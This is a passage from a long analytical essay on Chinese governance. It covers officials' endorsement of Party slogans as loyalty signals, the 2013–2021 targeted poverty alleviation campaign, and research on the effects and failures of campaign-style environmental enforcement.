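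Zeng explains the reversal mainly by timing. Jiang launched the "Three Represents" in 2000, two years before handing over the leadership. Outsiders had little reason to court a departing leader, so those who repeated the formulation were mostly protégés, and Jiang could see which of them were still loyal. Hu launched the Scientific Outlook near the start of a long term, when ambitious outsiders wanted to be noticed, so in Zeng's account the campaign served to recruit new followers. Hu's existing protégés could leave the public flattery to these newcomers because they had other ways to show loyalty, such as voting with Hu in the Central Committee.

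The two studies could both be right, because they cover different years and Jiang had retired before Zeng's period began. Zeng's explanation is plausible, but it is based on only two leaders. Still, the two results together show that the loudest praise does not necessarily come from the most loyal official. It may come from an insider proving loyalty or an outsider hoping to become an insider, and a reader needs to know who the official's patron is and how long the leader is likely to stay before guessing which.

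One of Zeng's control variables, how far a province's spending exceeded its own revenue, gave more consistent results than factional ties did. For all three slogans, provinces with larger deficits tended to publish more articles. Zeng does not emphasize this, but it is what one would expect if officials endorse slogans most eagerly when they depend on Beijing for money.

### Messages that few people believe

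Formulations also reach a much larger audience with no Party career to protect. The political scientist Haifeng Huang has studied why a government would spend money on messages that this audience finds dull or absurd.

Huang's first study, published in 2015, surveyed students at a Chinese university who had to take political education courses. The blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) reports that only 8.0% said they studied for these courses even somewhat actively. The rest listened casually or not at all, crammed for the exams or skipped classes. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to believe that the state was strong and less willing to take part in dissent. Huang concluded that such propaganda works as a signal, because a government that can make people sit through lectures they don't want can probably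 also keep order.

The blog post accepts the general argument but questions the mechanism. Students who remember more may be more capable, and may therefore judge the state's strength more accurately. A comment under the post, signed "HF", quotes the paper's answer. Huang controlled for academic standing, and so compared students of similar ability whose attentiveness differed for incidental reasons. This answers part of the objection, but students still chose how attentive to be.

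An experiment avoids the problem. In Huang, in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), 598 people recruited through a Chinese crowd-sourcing website answered a survey in April 2016. Huang assigned them at random to four groups. Three of the groups each read one piece of real propaganda:

- a poem idolising Xi, by an editor at Xinhua, with a photograph from Xi's tour of state media that February
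- an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had publicly challenged Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party
- a news report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with state television's New Year gala, which people in China had widely ridiculed

The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about the country, the government, and their willingness to join a "collective walk", a well-understood euphemism for a protest.

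The propaganda made people think worse of the regime and also made them less willing to protest. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to protest was 0.069 lower and interest in moving abroad was 0.047 higher in the three propaganda groups than in the fourth group. A combined attitude score, the sum of five such scales, was 0.188 lower. The poem lowered that score the most, by 0.313. The gala report, which had the blandest language, did not significantly change opinions.

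These effects are modest, and the sample was younger and better educated than the population. Many participants had probably seen the messages before, which would make the measured effects smaller than the real ones. People who have just read a menacing editorial may also be more careful about what they admit in a survey, although that would itself be a form of deterrence.

Both of Huang's studies are about citizens, so they are only indirect evidence about cadres. But the poem was an endorsement that someone inside the system wrote for a leader. The slogan in the photograph was "Central Television is surnamed Party; absolutely loyal; please inspect us". Such praise may help the career of the person who offers it, but in Huang's experiment it lowered readers' opinion of the regime.

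### When everyone repeats the phrase

Leaders learn the most from officials' endorsement of a phrase when some officials hold back. If only committed officials repeat it, leaders can tell who they are. As doubtful and indifferent officials join in to protect themselves, the group repeating the phrase becomes more like officials in general, and leaders learn very little from hearing any one of them say it. Once nearly everyone repeats it, leaders can learn only from the few who refuse.

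The drawbacks that Shih described shrink at the same time. Nobody stands out as a flatterer when everyone else is flattering too. And if no rival coalition exists, groveling to the leader doesn't close off any alternative.

Officials now have more occasions to repeat formulations. Mittelstaedt (2023), in *Party-Building through Ideological Campaigns under Xi Jinping*, counts one ideological campaign within the Party under Deng, one under Jiang, two under Hu, and five under Xi between 2013 and 2021. Holding so many would be self-defeating if their main purpose were to find out who is loyal. Mittelstaedt argues that they are meant to bind members to the Party centre and crowd out competing ideas. Andrew Mertha, in a study of an earlier campaign that Mittelstaedt cites, similarly thought that campaign was meant to "temper" members and make them more submissive. Campaigns can still do this when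 everyone passes, so repetition may go on disciplining officials after it has stopped testing their loyalty.

An ambitious official could try to stand out with more original praise, but this is dangerous because the Party scrutinises even expressions of devotion, as Bandurski points out in *Working Around the CCP's Insecurities*. Producing more of the approved material is safer. In early 2020, as a new coronavirus was spreading in Wuhan, the city and the surrounding province of Hubei held their annual political meetings. China Media Project found that four major local newspapers gave the meetings 148 pages, not counting some front pages and the printed texts of official reports. The vast majority of this coverage was simple praise for the achievements of 2019 and hopes for 2020.

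People can also repeat a phrase, or hear it constantly, without learning what it means. In the early 2000s the China scholar Graeme Smith used to ask staff at Tsinghua University in Beijing what the "Three Represents" were. A common answer was Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping and Jiang Zemin.

### Complaints about "false loyalty"

The Party knows that many endorsements are hollow. *Study Times* ran commentaries in 2016 and 2018 on the need to follow endorsement with action. In July 2018 Fan Zhengwei, deputy director of the commentary department at *People's Daily*, wrote in the same newspaper that cadres should "oppose 'false loyalty'" and that endorsement without adequate implementation was a prominent problem.

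The armed forces had the same problem. A 2016 *PLA Daily* headline said that the habit of endorsing without acting must not be permitted. In 2017 Liu Maojie, who directed political research at the Academy of Military Science, accused some in the ranks of carrying out orders "at a discount" and bending the rules. Liu presented this as a question of whether the Party controlled the army.

Most of these articles represent the views of influential individuals. But Wang points out that the complaint recurred for years and that Xi eventually took it up, which suggests a lasting worry among the leaders. The articles do not show how common the problem is, because they give no figures and because denouncing false loyalty is also a way for an author to display loyalty.

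Xueguang Zhou's fieldwork helps explain why the habit persists. A local official told Zhou that higher levels now sent down a great many designated projects and tasks, and that a report to superiors had to mention them. A report that described plenty of real work but left out the designated tasks was not a good one. The official could write this way without being cynical or disloyal, because superiors were asking for the phrases, and a cadre who spent the time on a local problem that was on nobody's list would have had less to show them.

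In remarks that the Party journal *Qiushi* published in January 2023, Xi proposed better study as the remedy. He said cadres could not stop at memorising "some concepts and tifa", and had to read the original documents and understand the principles behind them. Their superiors still have to check whether they have done so, largely through inspections, examinations and more written reports.

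## How a formulation becomes a campaign

An official can endorse a formulation with one paragraph of a speech. A campaign demands far more, because cadres have to leave their ordinary work and their careers come to depend on the result. A leader who wants one has to add several things to the phrase, usually in something like this order:

1. A top leader declares the task urgent, often at a conference that lower-level leaders have to attend.
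2. The Party sets up a leading group, a committee of department heads under someone senior enough to give all of them orders.
3. The centre sets numerical targets and a deadline.
4. Leaders at lower levels sign contracts of responsibility, which are written pledges to meet their share of the target.
5. Higher levels send down work teams. Perry (2019), in *Making Communism Work*, defines these as ad hoc units that higher Party and government bodies appoint, direct and dispatch for a limited time to carry out one mission.
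6. Inspectors check the results and punish officials who fail or cheat.
7. Party media publicise model villages and model cadres for others to copy.
8. The leaders declare victory, or they turn to something else and the campaign fades away.

The order varies. In Mao's campaigns, the models came early. According to Perry's *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns*, cadres went to model sites for training and then ran the campaign in their own districts.

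Most formulations probably never get past the first step. Leaders can announce many phrases, but a county has only one Party secretary, who cannot give dozens of tasks top priority at once. A phrase becomes a serious candidate for priority when the centre attaches a target to it and counts the result in cadres' appraisals. The Loop's *Community-driven poverty solutions in China* describes an organisation, identified only as "C", whose community-run projects had stalled even though they fitted Xi's 2013 rhetoric about a "Beautiful Village". They progressed only after 2015, when a national strategy made targeted poverty alleviation mandatory. This is only one case, and a count of stalled phrases would be much better evidence, but about two years also passed between Xi's first use of the poverty phrase and the full campaign.

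### Overriding the routine

Leaders need this apparatus because ordinary administration often fails to deliver what they want. Zhou's *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China* builds a theory on that failure and illustrates it with a sorcery scare of 1768, which the historian Philip Kuhn reconstructed. That spring, people in southern China began accusing strangers of stealing souls. Local officials, who knew most about the cases, judged correctly that they were isolated and had no political meaning. But they did not know whether to report them, because a false alarm would make them look incompetent and silence might later lead to a charge of hiding a plot.

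The Qianlong emperor suspected a rebellion and thought officials were covering it up. He ordered the whole bureaucracy to hunt for the ringleaders and punished officials who seemed to be shirking. The rest abandoned their own judgement and joined the hunt. By November it was clear there was no conspiracy, so the emperor called off the campaign and made scapegoats of some senior officials.

Zhou sees the same mechanism in the People's Republic, where leaders use campaigns to regain control when routine fails. Zhou says they launch one when routine cannot handle a crisis, when a crisis exposes faults in the routine, or when the bureaucracy has not adapted to a change of policy. Campaigns can even loosen control, as in the early 1980s, when Deng's leadership used one to move officials away from Mao's policies and towards reform.

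Zhou also tries to explain why officials do not resist. In the kind of bureaucracy the sociologist Max Weber described, rules bind superiors too, so an employee can cite them against an arbitrary order. Zhou argues that Chinese officials have little such protection because their careers depend on their superiors' personal judgement. They are therefore cautious until they know what their superiors want, and overzealous once they do. Emperors, as sons of heaven, claimed the power to override routine. The Party now claims that power as an organisation, and its committees can make separate government departments work on one task.

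Starting a campaign is risky for a leader because officials may use it to settle scores or pursue their own interests, and the leader may have to stop it. Zhou also expects campaigns to lose force as they become more frequent.

This account of how campaigns work is persuasive, but the three occasions are so broad that a leader can nearly always find one. The theory is therefore better at explaining why Chinese leaders can launch campaigns than which phrases will lead to one.

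### Targeted poverty alleviation, 2013–2021

"Targeted poverty alleviation" (*jingzhun fupin*, 精准扶贫) went through all eight steps. According to the State Council Information Office's *Poverty Alleviation* (2021), the official history of the campaign, Xi first used the phrase in 2013 while visiting Shibadong, a village in Hunan province. It was part of a longer remark about adapting policy to local conditions.

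Targeted poverty alleviation aimed to find out which households were poor and why, and to help each accordingly. Earlier programmes had mainly sent money to counties and villages the state designated as poor, so poor households elsewhere missed out. Local governments competed for the designation, and a few counties celebrated when they got it. This criticism comes from Tricontinental's *How Targeted Poverty Alleviation Has Changed the Structure of Rural Governance* (2020), a translated Chinese journal article that broadly favours the campaign.

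The first work teams went to poor villages in 2013, and in 2014 officials began compiling a national register of poor households. The general offensive, as Xi later called it, began only in 2015, with a national conference. About 70 million people were still below the poverty line, so officials had to lift roughly a million a month above it to finish by the end of 2020. The Party Congress of 2017 then named poverty, pollution and "major risks" as the targets of three "critical battles".

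By the deadline, no one in the countryside was to remain below the poverty line and none of the 832 designated counties was to remain poor. The line itself was a political choice. When the government raised it to 2,300 yuan a year in 2011, the official count of the rural poor rose from 27 million at the end of 2010 to 122 million. Besides raising incomes above the line, officials had to ensure that each household had enough food and clothing, as well as schooling, basic medical care and safe housing. The campaign's formulation for these requirements was "two assurances and three guarantees".

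The leaders of 22 provincial-level governments in central and western China signed pledges to the centre that they would succeed. The centre also required the Party secretaries and government heads of poor counties to stay in their posts until the work was done. Because the usual way out of a poor county is promotion, this gave ambitious officials a strong incentive to finish the work, and also to report success.

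Xi (2021), in *Speech at the National Conference to Review the Fight Against Poverty*, said that higher authorities had sent 255,000 work teams to the villages. More than 3 million cadres served in these teams or as "first secretaries", outsiders who took charge of a village's Party organisation. They worked alongside nearly 2 million township officials and millions of village officials.

Four levels of government set aside almost 1.6 trillion yuan over eight years, of which the central government paid 660 billion. The government cut back other major projects to find the money. Divided among the 99 million people whom the campaign is said to have lifted out of poverty, the total comes to about 16,000 yuan each, or seven years' income at the 2011 poverty line. Much of the work was building things such as roads and houses, so the poor did not receive all the money as cash. Lenders also provided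 9.2 trillion yuan in loans for the campaign.

### The campaign in one county

*Campaign-style enforcement* (Tsai 2026) describes how this worked in "County H", a poor, mountainous county in south-western China with 148 villages. The fieldwork ran from March 2016 to February 2019 and included interviews with 44 cadres and 45 villagers.

In October 2015 the county set up its own leading group, the Poverty Alleviation Battle Command. Until then, the deputy county chief for agriculture had been nominally responsible for poverty alleviation. If a cadre ignored instructions, the deputy chief had to send a written report to the Party committee, whose standing committee usually met once a month. The case then went to the discipline inspectors. In the meantime, the cadre had plenty of time to lobby or bribe someone.

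The county Party secretary headed the new command. Its members included a deputy secretary of the discipline commission, so it could hold cadres to account directly. Other members ran finance, education, transport and even the armed police. They met around a sand table, of the kind armies use to plan exercises, on which each village had a coloured label: blue for extreme poverty, red for poverty and white for villages that had finished.

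The work teams gave the province influence over the county. The provincial transport department sent a cadre who became a deputy county chief, led the poverty alleviation team and controlled a 22 million yuan road fund. Team members had to work in the county for at least 20 days a month. By an unwritten rule, those who served two years at county level and did well were promoted one grade when they returned. The county appraised their work, but it also needed the money they managed, so it might give them high marks however they had performed.

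Cadres also had to pair up with poor households. A division-level cadre took ten, a section-level cadre five and more junior staff two, and even schoolteachers took at least one. Township and village cadres scored each household on 17 indicators and counted those with a total below 60 as poor. Each poor household then got a card on its door with its cadre's name and mobile number. If the household reported being dissatisfied, the cadre lost part of a bonus and could not be promoted for two years.

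Before the county could record a household as out of poverty, both the household and its cadre had to sign a form. The rule gave poor families unusual power over officials, but it also gave officials a reason to buy signatures. Some people told Tsai that cadres had offered as much as 5,000 yuan for one, more than twice a year's income at the 2011 poverty line.

Tsai's evidence is unusually detailed, and much of it comes from internal documents. But it covers only County H, which Tsai considered one of the poor counties least likely to achieve lasting results.

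### Inspection and victory

Because so many officials had a reason to exaggerate, the centre checked repeatedly. From 2016 the national poverty office inspected the 22 provincial governments every year. The National Audit Office ran annual audits that covered all 832 poor counties, and the public could report abuses to a hotline. The Party also asked the eight small non-Communist parties to supervise the work in eight provinces.

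Perry's *Missionaries of the Party* (2021) describes how inspection teams moved suddenly and secretively from place to place, which made local cadres anxious. Some local governments used cameras and facial recognition to catch work team members who slipped away to see their families.

According to the State Council Information Office, the share of funds that auditors found misused fell from 36.3% in 2013 to 1.5% in 2020. Between January 2016 and November 2020, the authorities handled 337,700 cases of corruption and misconduct in poverty work and punished 241,300 people. These figures show that the centre was serious about enforcement and that cheating was common. Part of the fall in detected misuse could be due to officials learning to hide it.

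The campaign's models appeared together at a ceremony in Beijing on 25 February 2021. Xi praised Li Baoguo, who had worked on poverty in the Taihang Mountains for 35 years, and Zhang Guimei, who had brought schooling to girls in remote areas. He said that more than 1,800 Party members had died in the campaign and told officials to publicize their deeds.

At the same ceremony, Xi announced "complete victory" over absolute poverty. Beijing Review (2021) reported that the State Council's leading group on poverty became a new body for "rural vitalization" that day. Xi promised to keep most of the support policies during a transition period, so some of the campaign's arrangements continued under another name.

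Other campaigns never get such a clear ending. In October 2005 the Party announced a "great historic mission" to construct a "New Socialist Countryside", with better roads, schools and medical care. A few years later Perry thought it might already be fading.

### Are campaigns the opposite of bureaucracy?

Zhou calls campaign-style mobilization the "antithesis" of bureaucratic routine, but this is hard to reconcile with a campaign that relied on forms, scores, signatures and audits. Perry's work on managed campaigns differs from Zhou's account.

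In the New Socialist Countryside program, officials used many of the methods of Mao's campaigns. The city of Xuzhou sent 3,078 work teams to its villages. Every county Party secretary and magistrate in the country, more than 5,300 people, had to attend a week of training, which had not happened since Mao's time. Officials avoided the word "campaign" (*yundong*, 运动) because Deng had disowned mass movements, and spoke of an "activity" or an "action" instead. When Perry wrote about the program, many scholars believed that engineers and technocrats had replaced Mao's campaigns with orderly administration, except in birth control and emergencies.

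The leaders knew they were running a campaign without calling it one. Former premier Li Peng wrote in his diary that someone suggested this at a 1988 meeting on inflation. The meeting grew tense, and Li volunteered to take charge.

These managed campaigns also differed from Mao's. The leaders rejected class struggle and said the work would take many years. They borrowed the vocabulary of engineering and allowed more local variety; one city had eighteen types of model village. Grassroots officials largely replaced villagers as the people who ran the campaign and had to change their behaviour. Perry concludes that China's government is part revolutionary and part technocratic, and suggests that this mixture may help explain why the Chinese system has outlasted the Soviet one, whose fall many blame on a rigid bureaucracy.

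Perry and Zhou disagree less than the word "antithesis" suggests. Zhou also describes campaigns as "highly institutionalized" and says that officials now use them in everyday work. During the 2008 Olympics, for example, a province near Beijing sent cadres to every township in the areas surrounding the capital to keep order for several months. Perry and Zhou differ on what happens to a campaign when bureaucrats run it. Zhou expects routine to weaken it, while Perry thinks campaigns have survived partly because bureaucrats can rework the old methods. Perry (2024) goes further, pointing out that the Party sends work teams for routine policy as well as for crises, which leaves little boundary between the two.

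Kristen Looney's *Mobilizing for Development* (2020) compares China's rural campaigns with earlier ones in Taiwan and South Korea. Looney argues that campaigns were central to rural development in all three places, and that results differed because campaigns interacted differently with rural institutions, such as farmers' organisations. On this view, the same campaign can turn out differently depending on the institutions that carry it out, so campaigns and institutions should not be treated as alternatives.

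Chinese officials had made a similar comparison. In May 2005, a few months before the New Socialist Countryside began, the State Council sent a delegation to Seoul to study South Korea's New Village Movement of 1970 to 1980. Perry reports that the delegation returned with a very favourable assessment. Chinese observers also admired Taiwan's farmers' associations, which conveyed farmers' concerns to the government as well as official policy to farmers.

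Looney's cases are a problem for Zhou's claim that governments run campaigns because a vast country is difficult to govern, since Taiwan and South Korea are small. But both had authoritarian governments at the time, which fits Zhou's other claim, that campaigns depend on a leader's power to override the bureaucracy.

In *Managed Campaign and Bureaucratic Institutions in China*, Qingjie Zeng (2020) found that the poverty campaign weakened some features of rule-bound administration and strengthened others, and rejects a simple choice between campaign and bureaucracy. (Jinghan Zeng, who wrote *Slogan Politics*, is a different scholar.)

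County H offers plausible examples of both. The division of labour suffered when teachers had to look after poor households and a transport official led a poverty team. So did the chain of command, since a temporary deputy chief controlled money that the county's own leaders could not allocate. But the campaign also introduced written criteria for deciding who was poor, and it left better records. Tricontinental's article notes that many poor villages had at most three officials before the campaign. Local officials had often given a basic living allowance to relatives and friends. Under the new rules, they had to announce the list of poor households publicly and get villagers' approval. In these respects, the campaign made administration more rule-bound than it had been before.

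### Disputed results

The government reports that all 99 million people, 832 counties and 128,000 villages left poverty. Caixin Global's *Xi Declares Total Victory in Fight on Absolute Poverty* (2021) notes that this was by the government's own standards. Officials whose careers depended on the outcome supplied much of the data.

Even if the figures are right, the campaign does not deserve credit for the whole decline. By the official count, the number of rural poor fell by about 23 million in roughly a year, from 122 million in 2011 to about 99 million at the end of 2012, before Xi first used the phrase. Over the next eight years, it fell by an average of about 12 million a year. Economic growth and older programmes were evidently lifting people out of poverty before the campaign began.

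The State Council Information Office reasonably replies that the remaining poor were the hardest to help and that conventional methods would not have reached them. People who live in remote mountain villages or are too ill to work gain little from growth elsewhere. Both arguments can be true, and working out how far each one holds would require a comparison with similar places that the campaign left out.

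The campaign's drawbacks are easier to see. More than 2 million staff spent eight months just reviewing the household register. The offices that lent cadres to the villages had to manage without them. Village staff spent so much time filling in forms that the central government eventually ordered cuts in data collection. Officials concentrated on registered households and sometimes neglected their neighbours, who might be only slightly better off. Some relocated families received both a home and business premises, and ended up with far more property than the average farmer. Tricontinental's article is sympathetic to the campaign but concludes that the government could not keep running the countryside this way.

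The Party also had political reasons to accept these costs. A scholar of the campaign argues in the Current Digest of the Chinese Press (2026) that it gave the Party a chance to "repenetrate" the rural periphery by building up its organisation there.

Perry thinks the work teams' main effect may have been on their own members. In 2019 she wrote that few of the Party's grassroots practices were more "adaptive and effective" than work teams, but two years later she wrote that the teams were often not the most efficient or effective way to govern. She argued that they were good at tying educated people to the Party. In 2019 she interviewed dozens of young university teachers serving as first secretaries in Yunnan and Guizhou. They complained about hardship and long separations, but most seemed sincerely committed, and one compared the work to that of a Christian missionary. However, they had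 good reason to sound committed, because a Chinese university had arranged the interviews and they still hoped for promotion.

Perry cites Zeng's prediction that the villages would return to their earlier condition as soon as the work teams left. The leaders evidently worried about this too. In the victory speech, Xi ordered follow-up assessments and made local Party committees responsible for preventing a large-scale return to poverty. He also said that first secretaries and work teams would stay in villages, which meant that no one could test Zeng's prediction while they remained.

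## What campaigns achieve and how they fail

Most of the good evidence on what campaigns achieve comes from environmental enforcement, because pollution is easier for outsiders to check than poverty. Monitors record pollution by the hour, and satellites measure it independently. The government has also sent inspectors to different provinces at different times, so researchers can compare places that have had a campaign with places that have not yet had one.

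### Extra resources and clearer authority

China's five-year plan for 2006–2010 required the country to cut its energy intensity, the energy it uses per unit of economic output, by 20% (Center for Global Sustainability, 2026). In *Campaign-style enforcement and regulatory compliance*, Liu, Lo and colleagues (2015) studied how officials carried out the plan's energy and emissions policy, focusing on "decoupling", the gap between what an organisation adopts on paper and what its members do. In their account, a campaign narrows this gap by bringing extra resources, which make compliance less of a sacrifice, and by redistributing power, so that everyone knows whose orders count. They found that campaigns can raise compliance when they do both.

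*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Van Aken, 2015) objects that this finding relies on what the officials in charge said about themselves. Van Aken studied the same policy for two years, mainly in Chongqing, and joined local officials on their audits. In 2007 the city began publishing grades for its districts' energy savings. Over five years it gave no district a failing grade, although its own data show at least 17 occasions when it could have. Officials blamed poor data or defended "reasonable" adjustments for districts that were short of money or worried about jobs.

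Van Aken still calls the policy remarkably successful across the provinces, and Chongqing did relatively well. So a campaign can get results even when the grades are unreliable. But achieving some of those results did serious harm. As the deadline approached in autumn 2010, several local governments saved energy by switching off the electricity. Anping, a county in Hebei province, cut off homes as well as factories.

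### Central inspections

Researchers have studied the central environmental inspections, which began with a trial in Hebei in the winter of 2015–16, more closely than any other campaign. By September 2017, teams headed by serving or recently retired leaders of provincial or ministerial rank had spent about a month in each of the 31 provincial-level regions. The teams visited factories unannounced, took complaints from the public and questioned local leaders.

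By the official count, the authorities punished about 29,000 companies, detained 1,527 people and held 18,199 officials accountable in this first round. The fines came to 1.43 billion yuan, an average of about 49,000 yuan per company. That is trivial for a large power station, so the threat to officials' careers probably mattered more.

Karplus and Wu (2019), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, compared sulphur dioxide concentrations at coal-fired power plants under inspection with those at similar plants elsewhere. Concentrations fell by 25–27% while the inspectors were there and returned to their old level within about two months. Wu (2023), in *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, estimated a fall of 35–39%, again followed by a gradual return.

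Pollution rose again after the inspections, so plant managers evidently knew how to clean up but had too little reason to do it. If they had lacked the knowledge, they would have learned during an inspection and pollution would have stayed low. During inspections they relied on short-term measures that reduced electricity output as well as emissions, and afterwards they generated more electricity than before.

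Public complaints did not help much. People tended to report whatever was most noticeable nearby, including barbecue stalls, and did not single out the dirtiest power plants. Plants that attracted complaints cleaned up more during the inspection but went back to polluting sooner.

The effects are much smaller across whole cities. In *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China*, Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used daily readings from 285 cities between 2013 and 2019 to test whether air quality changed suddenly when inspectors arrived. The air quality index, on which higher numbers mean dirtier air, fell by 2.7 points from an average of 79.5, or about 3%. A second method found a drop of 3.4 points. Neither estimate is very secure, because both are only weakly statistically significant and because wind, rain and temperature also changed at about the time inspectors arrived, though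 the researchers adjusted for weather.

In the first month after the teams left, four of the six pollutants Feng and colleagues tracked were higher than expected and none was significantly lower. From the second month to the twelfth, coarse dust and sulphur dioxide were lower than expected, while nitrogen dioxide and ozone were mostly higher. Feng and colleagues suggest that local governments concentrated on pollution people could see or smell because it prompted the most complaints. But the estimated fall in dust ranged from about 3 to 13 units depending on the month, so the seasons or other policies may explain part of the fall.

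Another study of the inspections, *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality*, also found a "rather limited" average effect, but on different pollutants. It found significant falls in dust, fine particles and carbon monoxide, but not in sulphur dioxide. A small citywide effect is compatible with a large one at power plants, because much of a city's pollution comes from traffic, heating and building sites, which inspectors could do less about in a month.

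### Blue skies for special occasions

Governments also clean the air for particular dates. In 2014, internet users coined the wry term "APEC blue" for the clear skies over Beijing during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders.

The most expensive attempt to clean the air was for the 2008 Olympics. China spent more than US$10 billion on measures that included closing factories near Beijing and keeping half the city's cars off the road. *The promise of Beijing* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared the city with 28 others. Beijing's official pollution index averaged 109 before preparations began, 55 during the Games and 82 in the thirteen months after them. An earlier version of the paper calculated that 60% of the effect had gone by the end of October 2009. Critics had accused officials of manipulating the index, so the researchers also checked satellite measurements, which confirmed that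 the improvement was real but temporary.

The same pattern appears around smaller events, such as the "two sessions", the annual meetings of each locality's legislature and advisory body. In *Political Blue Sky*, Shi, Shi and Guo (2020) examined daily data for 319 cities from November 2013 to June 2018 and found that the air quality index was about 4.5% lower during the sessions. Visible pollution fell, but nitrogen dioxide and ozone, which the public cannot see, did not fall significantly. Air quality worsened sharply after the sessions ended. Guo told CNN (2016) that factories were probably raising output to make up for lost production.

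If a factory postpones a week's production during a temporary campaign, its neighbours may breathe the same pollution a week later, so the campaign's benefit is hard to judge from the campaign period alone.

### When the gains last

Beijing's next Olympics, the 2022 Winter Games, improved the air for longer. Gao, Lang and Jiang (2025), in *Assessing air quality improvements during the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics*, estimated how polluted the city would have been without the Games. From March to December 2021, the air was significantly cleaner than that estimate, and the benefits lasted for up to eight months after the Games.

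Gao and colleagues credit nearly a decade of preparation. Beijing had begun a five-year clean air plan in 2013 and a three-year "Blue Sky" plan in 2018, which replaced coal with cleaner fuels and tightened industrial standards. Fine-particle pollution in the city fell 54% between 2012 and 2020. The Games were only one part of this effort, and it is hard to say how much they added. Covid restrictions in the spring of 2022 may also have kept the air cleaner for a while.

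Regular inspections may have a lasting effect too. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) examined whether important firms were able to violate emission standards more often, combining confidential government data on industrial firms from 2014 to 2018 (16,870 yearly observations). Before the inspections, a firm had roughly 7% more violations for each additional percentage point of its city's industrial output that it produced. (The paper puts this at 0.07%, apparently by misreading a logarithmic coefficient.) The relationship disappeared in 2017 and was still absent in 2018, when no full round of inspections was under way.

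Laoganma, which makes a popular chilli sauce, had such influence in the city of Guiyang, where it paid a great deal of tax. To attract one of its plants, a local government paid for the company's pollution control and signed a contract limiting inspections by the environmental bureau. Residents had long complained of greasy fumes. Central inspectors arrived in April 2017 and received 19 complaints about the company in three days. They summoned it four times that year, and it eventually installed new technology and moved a factory.

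In the published version, Shen and colleagues (2025) conclude that inspections can reduce violations even between rounds if firms expect the inspectors to return. But they measured the gap between influential firms and others, which could close while both still pollute too much. Inspectors also visited every province, so the study has no uninspected group for comparison.

Dong, Ran and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of why some gains last. They studied "administrative talks" between 2014 and 2016, in which environmental authorities summoned local leaders to answer for poor results. They found that the effects outlasted the campaign when the centre took back both formal authority (the right to make a decision) and real authority (effective control over it). The effects were also stronger where local officials were older, better educated or longer in the job.

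The power plants Wu studied partly fit this explanation. Pollution returned fastest at plants that outranked the city government, because nobody in the city could give them orders once the campaign ended. But the centre had authority over those plants, and automatic monitors were already tracking air quality. Karplus and Wu infer that central leaders were unable or unwilling to keep up the pressure. Authority therefore seems necessary for a lasting effect, but leaders must also keep using it after the campaign, when they may care more about electricity or growth.

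Repeating a campaign does not guarantee this either. Wu found weaker effects when inspectors returned a second time, as plants learned how seriously to take them. Zhou's prediction that campaigns lose force with use fits the power plants better than it fits the influential firms in Shen's data.

### Overshoot

A campaign can also fail by doing too much. Under escalation down the hierarchy (*cengceng jiama*), each level of government sets a stricter target than the one it received, partly to be safe and partly to outdo its neighbours. In a hypothetical case where a province, a city, a county and a township each add 10%, the villages receive a target 46% above the original (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46).

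In 2017, the government wanted households in northern China to stop burning coal for heat. Hebei's target for the year was 1.8 million households, but the province reported converting more than 2.5 million, mostly to natural gas. There was not enough gas that winter, and some homes had lost their coal stoves before the new heating worked. In Quyang County, teachers held lessons outdoors because it was warmer in the sun than in the classrooms. In December, the environment ministry told 28 cities to let people burn coal where conversion was unfinished.

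This could happen without anyone in the chain disobeying. The target counted only conversions, so a county that converted extra households looked energetic. Because the shortage was regional, the county's leaders could blame it on the gas companies.

### Paperwork and performance

Chongqing's grades are a case of formalism, since the city produced the audits, scores and reports the campaign required without giving anyone a failing grade. In this kind, officials perform for their superiors. The political scientist Iza Ding has studied a related performance for the public.

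Ding spent months inside a city environmental bureau in 2013, before the central inspections. The inspectors were busy and polite and answered complaints promptly, but had little power over the polluters. Ding calls this "performative governance". In The China Project's *The performative state of China's environmental governance*, Ding explains that a short-handed state under strong public pressure can use the words, gestures and symbols of good governance to calm people's anger. A weak office has little reason to perform without public pressure, and if it had enough capacity it could deal with the pollution instead.

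Ding's account is more sympathetic to officials than the usual complaint about formalism, which treats empty activity as a fault of character. Urging an inspector to be more sincere will not reduce pollution if the inspector lacks the power to close a factory. But lack of power is only part of the explanation. Shen and colleagues point out that many local bureaus were short of funds and received part of the pollution fees and fines, which gave them a financial reason to let firms go on polluting, whatever their powers.

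### Closing everyone

Officials under pressure may also stop distinguishing between firms that break the rules and firms that keep them. The political scientist Denise van der Kamp calls this "blunt force regulation" in Made in China Journal's *Clean Air at What Cost* (2023). She argues that it is partly a way for leaders to control their own bureaucracy. Beijing can easily see whether a factory has closed, but to enforce an emissions standard it needs thousands of local inspectors to take honest readings and resist their bosses.

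In 2019 the environment ministry publicly criticised Lanshan district in Linyi, a city in Shandong province, for neglecting pollution and then shutting businesses indiscriminately. More than 400 wood-panel makers had stopped production at the same time, and many restaurants had closed. The ministry had issued guidance against such "one cut of the knife" enforcement the year before, so local officials knew that it disapproved, but they were evidently more afraid of a bad air-quality result.

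Blunt closures probably reduce pollution while they last. Their main long-term harm is that they weaken the incentive to comply, because an owner who has paid for filters loses as much business as one who has not. Smaller firms are especially exposed, since large ones can lobby officials through their own connections. In *Tightening the grip*, Kostka and Zhang (2018) warn that campaigns bring quick results but may undermine enforcement based on law.

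Some places have tried to fix the incentive with "white lists", described in *Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward* (2019). Officials can promise a firm that meets strict standards an exemption from the next campaign. This works only if they keep the promise when they are under pressure themselves.

### Campaigns against formalism

The leadership has fought formalism largely with the methods that help produce it. An education campaign in 2013 and 2014 made formalism the first of four bad habits that cadres had to correct. The Party named 2019 a year of reducing burdens on the grassroots, and told officials to cut documents and meetings for counties and lower levels by 30–50%. In 2024 it issued detailed rules on reducing those burdens.

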